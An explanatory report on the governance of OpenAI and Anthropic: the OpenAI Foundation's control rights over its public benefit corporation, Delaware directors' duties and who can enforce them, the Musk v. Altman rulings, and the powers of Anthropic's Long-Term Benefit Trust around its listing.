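The difference matters most for Microsoft. Its stake of roughly 27% at the closing was more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation, so no removal could have succeeded without its support under either rule. If the March 2026 funding diluted Microsoft too and it bought no new shares, it now holds about 30% of the shares outside the Foundation, which is too little to block a removal alone unless the Foundation's shares count.

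Not For Private Gain warns that investors could remove directors they consider too focused on the mission. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite" because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with anyone it chooses. Investors would also have to win a difficult vote to remove a director. Removals could still damage a director's reputation or make the Foundation cautious about whom it appoints next, but investors could not use them to take over the board.

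### Six actions that need the Foundation's approval

Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval in advance to:

1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend Article III of its charter, which contains its mission;
3. agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in company charters usually covers mergers and sales of the whole business, or a sale of its material assets;
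4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for Class B stock in acquisitions and similar deals;
6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

Items 4, 5 and 6 protect the appointment power. Without them, the PBC could create a new class of stock with more votes and leave the Foundation with a share that controlled nothing. Item 2 protects both the mission statement and the rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Both are in Article III, so the PBC can't delete that rule without the Foundation's approval.

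The list covers the company's structure and leaves business decisions to the PBC's board. That board can choose a chief executive, set a budget, launch a product, borrow money, sign a cloud contract or lobby against a law without asking the Foundation. The Safety and Security Committee has a separate right of approval over safety matters. Outside safety matters, the Foundation can only refuse the listed changes or replace the directors.

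Some of the wording is open to dispute. Item 3 applies to material assets of the PBC and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole", so a sale of one product line might not qualify. Item 6 covers only amendments that harm the Class N holder disproportionately, so the PBC might argue that a change affecting every class equally needs no approval. According to paragraph 7, "definitive documents" describe the approvals further. These include the charter, which anyone can obtain, but others may be private.

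### Notice to the attorney general

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the mission in the PBC's charter, or a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole appointment right or materially reduces its Class N rights. The notice rule for moving a headquarters is in the same paragraph.

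If the PBC wanted to merge with a rival, for example, it would need the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would notify the attorney general and wait three weeks before giving it. As with a headquarters move, the attorney general has no veto. To stop the merger, he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court, probably arguing that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the mission. Three weeks is also short for a deal of this size, given that OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the two attorneys general before it completed the restructuring.

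The notice rule covers fewer actions than the approval rule. The Foundation could approve new governance guidelines without telling California, and paragraph 19 doesn't mention additional Class N stock. Delaware's terms may cover some of the missing actions. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that its attorney general would receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a broader phrase that comes without a list of specific actions.

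### The freedom to give up control

Under the last sentence of paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides "whether to relinquish the Class N Common Stock, if ever." The six approvals in paragraph 7 also last only "as long as" the Foundation holds that stock, so the board could end both the appointment power and the approvals with a single decision. The terms on the Safety and Security Committee in paragraphs 9 and 11 have no such condition, so that committee's authority might continue, depending on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

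Outsiders can't take the Foundation's control by buying shares, but the Foundation can surrender it. Under paragraph 5, the Foundation's directors must act in furtherance of the mission, so giving the stock away for nothing would be very hard to defend. A board could make a better case for surrendering control by arguing that OpenAI could not raise enough money under nonprofit control and that the mission would suffer if better-funded rivals won.

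OpenAI has argued along those lines before. In the May 2025 letter, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that without a way to compete with better-funded businesses, its ability to ensure beneficial AGI "will be compromised". They were defending a plan that kept the nonprofit in control, but the same reasoning could support giving up that control. The argument may come up again as OpenAI prepares for a stock market listing, for which it filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

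The attorney general would probably hear beforehand if the Foundation planned to surrender the stock that elects the board. Paragraph 19 does not mention such a surrender, but it would most naturally count as a change of control. The Foundation could object that the paragraph applies only when it consents to someone else's action, and that giving up the stock would be its own decision. A judge would probably reject that argument because it would exclude the most important change of control. A clause in paragraph 19 that explicitly covered surrender could have prevented this dispute.

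### One group of people on two boards

A right to appoint a company's directors is a check on the company only if the people who appoint are different from the people they appoint. In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and Not For Private Gain found that nine of them were also the PBC's directors. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. On its structure page, OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together.

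The overlap between the two boards becomes a problem when the Foundation has a reason to use its powers. If the PBC's board approved a profitable plan that harmed the mission, the Foundation's board should consider removing the directors responsible. But nine of its ten members would be judging their own decision, which they had made as PBC directors under different duties. The same applies to the six approvals. If the PBC's directors voted to sell a large part of the company, almost the same people would decide whether the Foundation should allow it.

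Paragraph 14 gives OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least one more director who serves only on the Foundation's board, which would make two. If all ten directors voted and a simple majority decided, a removal would need six votes, so at least four people who sit on both boards would have to vote to remove a colleague or themselves. Two independent directors can ask questions and put objections on record, but the Foundation would need six for them to win a vote alone.

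The Foundation's board chooses its own members, so nobody outside can vote to replace them. The nine people who run the PBC therefore also have most of the votes on who will supervise it in future. The remedy in paragraph 21 is annual training, which must teach directors who serve on both boards that their duties are to the mission and "not to private or other interests". Outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company these directors are supposed to supervise, give the training.

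The nonprofit's right to appoint directors could even shield the PBC's board instead of holding it to the mission. Not For Private Gain notes that if most of the directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the right would mostly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Stock that keeps investors from choosing the board does so whether the board serves the mission or itself. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover. Musk had made his bid that month.

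The overlap can reasonably be defended, since a single board made the business decisions and guarded the mission before the restructuring. Fried and Reiter conclude that, for now, the Foundation's directors still exercise control directly, as they did under the earlier structure. If these nine people put the mission first, it does little harm that they meet as two boards. But control then depends on their character and no longer on the Class N stock. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, an article on the October agreements, describes the Foundation's board members as largely deferring to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who sits on both boards.

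### What the nonprofit lost

The nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps. The blogger jeanne-s (2026) writes that under the old structure, early investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. The caps were meant for the case in which AGI proved almost unimaginably valuable. Altman said in 2020 that OpenAI might then capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have it, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

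In exchange, the Foundation received a much larger share of ordinary profits. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Call the total payout at which all the caps are reached *T*. Using the reported figure of about 2%, the nonprofit would have received 2% of everything up to *T* and all of it after that. It now receives 26% of everything, leaving the warrant and later dilution aside. The two deals pay the same when the total payout *V* satisfies:

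0.02*T* + (*V* − *T*) = 0.26*V*

This gives *V* ≈ 1.32*T*. The new deal pays the Foundation more below that point, and thirteen times as much until the caps are reached. The old deal pays more only above it, in the extreme outcomes for which OpenAI designed the caps. If OpenAI paid out three times *T*, the nonprofit would have received about two-thirds of the total under the caps, compared with 26% now. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate *T* or judge how likely the company is to exceed it.

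The warrant returns part of that upside by giving the Foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which put the whole company at about $500 billion. For the warrant to pay out, the company would therefore have to be worth more than about $5 trillion, or even more if OpenAI issues new shares. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025.

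Not For Private Gain points out that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, while a Foundation committee decides whether to delay a model for safety reasons. The Foundation's 26% stake has the same effect on a smaller scale. The directors don't receive the gains themselves, but a charity that expects to fund medical research with the money has a legitimate reason to want the share price to rise.

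The other loss concerns AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded them. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI once OpenAI built it. Not For Private Gain reports that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI and that the Foundation has no special right to govern it. The Foundation now governs AGI as it does any other product, through its committee's approval on safety matters and its choice of directors. The group accepts that the old right would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing, since investors would have been buying shares in a company that might have to withhold its most valuable product.

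### Arguments that the control is real

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the restructuring was neither a sale nor a conversion, and that nonprofits commonly control for-profit companies. They cited Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the legal point but doesn't show that control would work the same way in practice. Fried and Reiter note that the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so it has no outside investors to satisfy. OpenAI's investors and employees own most of the PBC.

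The attorneys general rely on their own supervision. Under the December 2024 plan, the PBC would have operated outside the nonprofit's control, so the two states' power over charities would have given them almost no influence on it. Because the Foundation can now appoint directors and halt models, the states can ask whether it uses those powers for the mission and take it to court if it doesn't. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said after the agreement that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. The states could have done something similar under the old structure, when the nonprofit controlled far more, but they now have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings.

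Fried and Reiter make the strongest case that the nonprofit's control is real, although they regard it as a danger. They think the October 2025 structure is very similar to the earlier one because directors whom investors cannot replace still run the company. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced an end to sales by the Israeli licensee. The dispute cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value, and the licensee gained a permanent right to sell the ice cream. Two companies are a small sample, but the Ben & Jerry's case shows that such rights can have large effects when directors use them.

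The other company in their sample is OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, when the nonprofit still managed the business, its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. After five days the board reinstated him, and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to step down. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever", with five new independent directors and better governance rules. One anonymous former employee told Obsolete that the new board was full of Altman loyalists.

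That board had more legal power than the Foundation has today, and its opponents defeated it without having to challenge it in court. The Foundation's present rights are valid, and investors can't take them away. But they give it weaker control than the structure in force until October 2025 did, and using them in practice depends on directors who would have to act against a company they also run.

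## Directors' duties and who can enforce them

The Foundation controls OpenAI by choosing its directors, and Anthropic's status as a PBC is a promise about how its directors will behave. In both companies, directors make most decisions without anyone else's approval. The value of these concessions therefore depends on what the law requires of directors and who can sue when they fail to meet those requirements.

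### The default duty of a PBC director

Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit in its charter, but it does not specify how much weight each gets. A board can therefore repeatedly favor profit and still claim to have balanced all three.

Under the same section, directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an unsafe AI model may have a claim against the company under other law, but cannot sue its directors for balancing badly. Directors also satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if they informed themselves, had no personal stake, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

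Suppose Anthropic's board has a finished model, and the safety staff ask for three more months of tests. If the directors read the staff's report and discuss it, the statute very probably protects them whether they release the model anyway or wait and give up three months of revenue. The duty affects the process directors follow far more than the decision they reach.

Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. A director with a large shareholding can therefore count as disinterested when voting on a release that would raise the share price.

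PBC status thus frees directors more than it obligates them. It is accurate to report that a PBC "must consider" the public, but wrong to report that it "must put safety first" unless its charter adds such a rule.

Section 366 also requires the company to give its stockholders a report at least every two years. The report has to cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so it assesses its own work. The law doesn't require an outside audit or publication, but a company can require either in its charter or bylaws. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a public report every year, but paragraph 17 doesn't specify that the report must cover any of those four items. OpenAI has to meet both requirements.

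### The stake needed to sue

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million. For listed companies worth more than $100 million, $2 million is the lower threshold.

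Anthropic's listing shows how much this matters. The company raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above that price (Stan, 2026).

| Date | Test that applied | Smallest stake that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, private company | 2% of shares | About $19.3 billion |
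| November 2026, at the $83 offer price | $2 million of shares | About 24,100 shares |
| November 2026, at the first day's close | $2 million of shares | About 20,600 shares |

The listing cut the necessary stake nearly 10,000-fold. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so without the dollar alternative the necessary stake would have risen to 2% of that, or $30 billion. If the share price halved, stockholders would need twice as many shares. They can also pool their holdings, so at the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each would have been enough.

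OpenAI is still private. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% is worth about $17 billion, which limits these suits to the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other investors. OpenAI's planned stock market listing would lower its threshold to $2 million as well.

The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) section applied the threshold only to derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, so a smaller holder could have argued that a suit in their own name needed no minimum holding. The current text, which dates from 2020, covers any "individual, derivative or any other type of action". Read literally, it would also stop a state attorney general from suing over the balance.

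Even a stockholder who meets the threshold can normally bring a derivative suit only if they owned stock when the directors made the decision, so a person who bought Anthropic shares at the listing could not use them to challenge a decision from 2025. The stockholder must also usually ask the board to bring the case itself, or show why asking would be pointless.

### What a stockholder's suit could win

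A suit would be most likely to succeed if the directors did not inform themselves or had a personal stake. For example, the statute's protection would no longer apply if a board approved a release without seeing the safety results, or if a director owned a supplier that would profit from it. A court might then order the company to stop or require the board to reconsider the decision properly. The case might also make internal documents public.

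An award of damages is less likely. Delaware lets a charter shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance is neither disloyal nor in bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The directors of a PBC with the usual shield would therefore pay nothing for an honest failure. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company, not to the public that the failure harmed.

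A stockholder also could not win a ruling that the mission comes first, since the statute requires only balance. An investor who thinks Anthropic's board gave up too much revenue for safety could sue under the same section with the same $2 million of stock. Investors who buy shares to make money are probably more likely to sue than safety advocates, but the rule that protects a board from the advocates would protect it from these investors too.

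In a letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) called the obligation "toothless in practice" and noted that no reported case had ever enforced a PBC's public benefit. The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because most PBCs have been private companies, where anyone with 2% of the stock can often put pressure on the board without suing. Anthropic now has public stockholders who can meet the threshold for suing and have no other way to influence the board. That makes a first case more likely, though the deference to directors would still make it hard to win.

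### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI accepted a stricter duty for directors' decisions on safety and security. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General describes a provision in the OpenAI PBC's charter that requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain again called this the most important concession, partly because of the interests it excludes.

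Anthropic's board could legitimately weigh a quarter's revenue in deciding to release a model early. Under the rule, if OpenAI's board released a model early for that reason despite a safety concern, considering the revenue would be a violation, however careful the board's process was.

The rule does not settle what the board should do, though. Directors can argue that an early release serves the mission by bringing AI's benefits to humanity sooner or by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. They can also argue that revenue pays for safety research, because the rule excludes profit as a goal in itself but not as a means to the mission. To prove a breach, someone would need evidence of the directors' actual reasons, such as minutes, emails or testimony.

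The rule also has a legal weakness. A charter provision cannot contradict Delaware law, and an investor might argue that this one does, because section 365 requires directors to balance competing interests. The memorandum responds by citing section 141(a), which allows a charter to change how a board manages the company. Not For Private Gain's 2025 letter, co-written by the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, asked for a clause that would put the mission first in every decision, which suggests that its signatories thought such clauses lawful. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

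The rule may, however, be easier to enforce than the balancing duty. The 2% threshold applies to suits that enforce balancing. A stockholder who alleged that directors had weighed profits in a safety decision would be enforcing the charter, so the threshold arguably would not apply. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that employees are among the owners of the 47% of the PBC that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft held. If the threshold does not apply, an employee with only a few shares could sue.

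### Four hard cases

Nobody has published a definition of "safety and security issues". A commentary in Fortune (2026) called this a danger to investors, who cannot tell which decisions the rule removes from ordinary business judgment. It is also a problem for the public, because the PBC's directors classify each decision first. If they call it commercial, the balancing test applies again, with its generous protection for directors.

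The clearest guidance is in paragraph 9, where the Safety and Security Committee's work covers "safety and security processes and practices" in "model development and deployment". Paragraph 8 includes that committee's decisions but is not limited to them.

Choosing a release date is a commercial decision if the choice is between Tuesday and Thursday for publicity, but a safety decision if the model would be released before its tests are finished. In a safety decision, the directors must ignore a rival's launch the same week except as it bears on the mission. The case is less clear when a model has passed every threshold but some staff want another month before release. Paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a release even when the thresholds would allow it, so the decision can still be about safety after the model has passed.

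A contract to supply a model to a defense ministry is partly a sale, and its price and length look commercial. But use under the contract is deployment, and whether the model may select targets without human approval, or run without the usual safeguards, is a matter of safety in the ordinary sense. The decision to work with a military at all is the hardest part to classify. The PBC could call it a choice of customer, while a critic could say that "security" plainly includes war. The text more strongly supports applying the rule to the conditions of use than to the choice of customer.

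**Lobbying.** OpenAI might spend money to defeat a bill that would force it to test its models. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can easily conflict with the mission. An advocate for coverage could argue that such a bill is a safety issue related to the enterprise. An opponent could argue that lobbying changes no model and is part of neither development nor deployment, which is probably the stronger reading. Even if the advocate prevailed, the committee would have trouble claiming a veto, because its approval right in paragraph 9 refers back to the narrower description.

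A company can train a model for internal use only, and the model can still be stolen or cause damage inside the company's systems. Since paragraph 9 mentions development, the training is a safety matter, and the directors' mission-only duty should apply. The committee's power to stop the training is less certain. It can require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. On one reading, halting a release is the strongest measure available, so the committee could not stop the training of a model that nobody plans to release. On another, the phrase is only an example of the general power, and the separate approval right covers training as well. The contract that creates the approval right probably settles this, but outsiders cannot read it.

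### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the PBC's board cannot dissolve it. Two of the documents that define its powers, the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution and the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, remain unpublished. The "effective approval right" that the contract must create could mean that a decision takes effect only if the committee votes for it, or that a decision stands unless the committee objects. The difference matters a lot because the directors are part-time, and under the second arrangement a missed meeting amounts to consent.

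Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all meetings of the board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any further information the board gets about safety and security. The chair would not learn this way about problems that managers never report to the board.

Paragraph 13 may be more useful. It requires the PBC to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Few clauses in the memorandum specify who decides a dispute. The Foundation could use this access to assign the committee its own engineers. Not For Private Gain argues that the committee needs full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors alone cannot realistically oversee thousands of employees.

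The memorandum allows the committee's other members to sit on the PBC's board. Paragraph 14 requires a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, but that director need not join the committee. Any member who sits on both boards is reviewing a company they also direct. The mission-only rule eases the legal conflict because, on safety questions, that person owes the same duty to the mission in both roles and need not consider stockholders' interests in either. The rule does not address people's reluctance to overrule their own earlier decisions.

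The committee is moderately protected against being weakened later. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period, whereas a change of control requires 21 days' notice. The attorney general also receives material amendments to the contract "promptly", which may mean after they take effect.

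All of this concerns what the committee may do. Paragraph 11 provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority, so a committee that never used that authority would not breach the paragraph. Finding out whether the committee has used it requires evidence of what the committee has done.

### Who could bring a case

| Possible enforcer | What it could enforce | Main obstacle |
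|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | The restructuring agreements and the duties of the Foundation's directors | They reach the PBC only through the Foundation |
| Stockholders | The balancing duty and the charter | The ownership threshold and the courts' deference to directors |
| Donors to the nonprofit | Terms they attached to their gifts | Proving the terms, and suing in time |
| Rivals, users and the public | Nothing in these documents | No standing |

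The attorneys general have the broadest claim. Under paragraph 5, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries, and "shall" act to further the mission with loyalty and care. The clause mostly restates duties that directors of any Delaware nonprofit already have, but it puts them in a contract that California can enforce in the San Francisco court named in paragraph 24.

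California's attorney general has no direct power over a PBC's business judgment. If the PBC released a model despite a serious known danger, he would have to show that the Foundation failed, for example because its committee allowed the release for commercial reasons. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum helps him less directly than its strong wording suggests, because it literally states only that the PBC's charter contains the mission-only rule. That statement stays true even if a director breaks the rule, so the attorney general would have to argue that the memorandum also implies compliance with it.

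He would also need evidence. Paragraph 18 gives his office meetings with a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year and with senior PBC staff every quarter. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to also require records of the Safety and Security Committee's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision, but the memorandum does not.

The memorandum lists no remedy and no end date. Under paragraph 27, OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to release it, and the text does not require a public hearing first.

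A rival has no claim under the memorandum, even to enforce the OpenAI Charter's stop-and-assist promise, which would benefit that rival.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided about enforcement

Elon Musk was both a rival of OpenAI and a donor to it, but only his role as a donor got him to trial. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that the gifts created a charitable trust, meaning property that the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose. He said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

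In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Elon Musk's lawsuit continued. Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to block it if Musk's donations had clearly created a trust, and that without a trust he would have no standing. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor in Delaware, told the magazine that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

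In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) then challenged Musk's standing directly, arguing that he had not made the cash donations himself. The money had passed through another charity that collected money for OpenAI in its early days, and through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a sponsoring charity owns and from which the donor recommends grants.

The judge rejected the argument in January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. The California Supreme Court had held in 1964 that people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust may sue alongside the attorney general, partly because one public office cannot police every charity. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over the terms of a gift for a professorship in surgery. The judge concluded that Musk could sue both as the trust's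 creator and through his special interest in it. It did not matter that his gifts went through intermediary funds, since he had advised the gifts and the funds had followed his advice. She wrote that a contrary ruling would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

A gift to an organization can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the organization's general purposes. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached his two terms, and the judge left that question for trial. She did not find that OpenAI had broken a promise, or even that an enforceable promise existed.

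The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI did not decide whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, jurors took less than two hours to find the claims too late and did not get past the first question on the verdict form. Musk had three years to sue and filed in August 2024, so he needed to show that he could not have discovered the breach before August 2021. He argued that the breach was complete, or known to him, only with Microsoft's 2023 investment, while OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary it had set up in 2019. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

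Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, said the verdict was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Both can be right. The verdict ended this case on timing and left the January ruling on standing in place. That ruling is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, so other judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

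Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, and Fortune reported her view that an appeal could be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. If the court hears the case, OpenAI could also ask it to reject Musk's standing, and a ruling to that effect would close this route to other donors.

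The timing problem will recur whenever a company drops a promise in stages. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, took further investment from Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and restructured in 2025. A donor who sued at the first stage might have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge, while one who waited until the last stage found that the deadline had passed. Anyone relying on a founding promise needs a dated record of each change and has to decide early which change counts as the breach.

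Donors' suits could in theory achieve far more than stockholders' suits. Musk asked for Sam Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and his damages expert attributed $134 billion of the company's value to his gifts. But donors can bring such suits only where a charity accepted their money. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company with no nonprofit above it, so it has no charitable donors to sue it and no attorney general supervising it as a charity. Apart from its stockholders, the main check on its directors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of them.

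## Who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Nobody can outvote Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) for its seats on the board, because only its Class T stock counts in those elections. The only way to defeat its right to elect directors is to change the document that grants it. The trust's value as a safeguard therefore depends on who can amend or end its powers, and on how many of them have to agree.

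### What Anthropic described in 2023

Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023 as a new kind of stockholder, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic reasoned that even a public benefit corporation's directors do not answer to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them.

Anthropic created Class T stock for the trust when it closed its Series C funding round. The trust's share of the board would grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority within four years. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

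Anthropic wanted the trust to deal with rare, high-stakes questions, such as whether the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks "rather than prioritizing being the first to market". It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business.

Morley and colleagues listed three ways to change the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree on the change.
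- The trustees and the directors agree on it. This route closes once the trust can elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees and directors they had chosen could otherwise rewrite the rules between them.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves it without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". It said the trust was an experiment, few such designs are right on the first try, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. There is a good argument for such a clause. Fried, the Harvard scholar who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, told Fortune (2026) that the ice cream maker's independent directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much it cost their owner, Unilever.

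If stockholders can easily use the failsafe to override the trust, the trust can only advise. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Whether that is right depends largely on the share of votes needed to use the failsafe, which Anthropic's 2023 description left out. At 55%, a few large investors might be able to use it, while at 90%, a single investor with a large stake could block it.

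### Looking for the override in the certificate

A company's certificate of incorporation is public, so outsiders looked there first. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another post from AI Lab Watch, found that an older version required two things to change the trust's provisions. At least 75% of the board had to support the change, and it also needed either 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock, or an alternative vote by class.

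The second hurdle would have protected the trust well. On a board of five, 75% means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, the other two could not have changed anything alone. That fits poorly with Anthropic's description of a failsafe that works without the trustees. The post called this description "odd and misleading" if it referred to these clauses, and suggested that it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

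In the later certificate, which Anthropic amended in September 2026, loops also found no clause that would let other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, which would end the trust's power over the board, but only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. The post concluded that any means of dismantling the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

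The certificate alone doesn't show how secure a clause requiring the trust's consent is, because the trust agreement determines who acts for the trust and what instructions they must follow. If that agreement lets a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees or rewrite their duties, those stockholders could obtain the trust's consent. Morley and colleagues had written that the certificate, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment processes. Either a later amendment removed the failsafe from the certificate, or the certificate had always relied on the trust agreement for it.

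The certificate implies that the trust is a party to a second unpublished document, the voting agreement, and loops noted that this agreement might require the trust to choose its directors in a particular way. If it does, the trust's right to elect four directors could amount to a right to approve candidates chosen by others.

The trust's rules were still undisclosed on October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The article described the trust as able to block important decisions. The published descriptions of the trust, however, give it advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, but no veto. Unless the unpublished documents give it more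 power, the trust would have to block such an action through its directors.

### A majority with an empty seat

In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the company met its four-year deadline. By October three of the trust's directors were in office: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom loops identified as the investors' choice.

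The trust therefore had the right to fill a majority of the board's seats but, with one of them empty, held only half the votes. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The founders and the investors' director could therefore prevail on most decisions even if the trust's directors all opposed them, though the trust could have prevented this at any time by filling the empty seat. Checking whether the trust's four seats give it control also requires counting the sitting directors.

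### What the listing changed

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give the founders collective control of most corporate votes. The resulting Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, and carries 50.1% of the general vote even when Anthropic issues more stock. Because charter amendments start with the board, the trust's directors had a vote on this change.

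The general vote and the vote for the trust's directors are separate. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warned against adding them together as if they were shares of one vote.

| Decision | Who decides it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing four of seven directors | The trust, through Class T, with an extra approval for one seat |
| Electing the other three directors | The Founder LLC, through its 50.1% |
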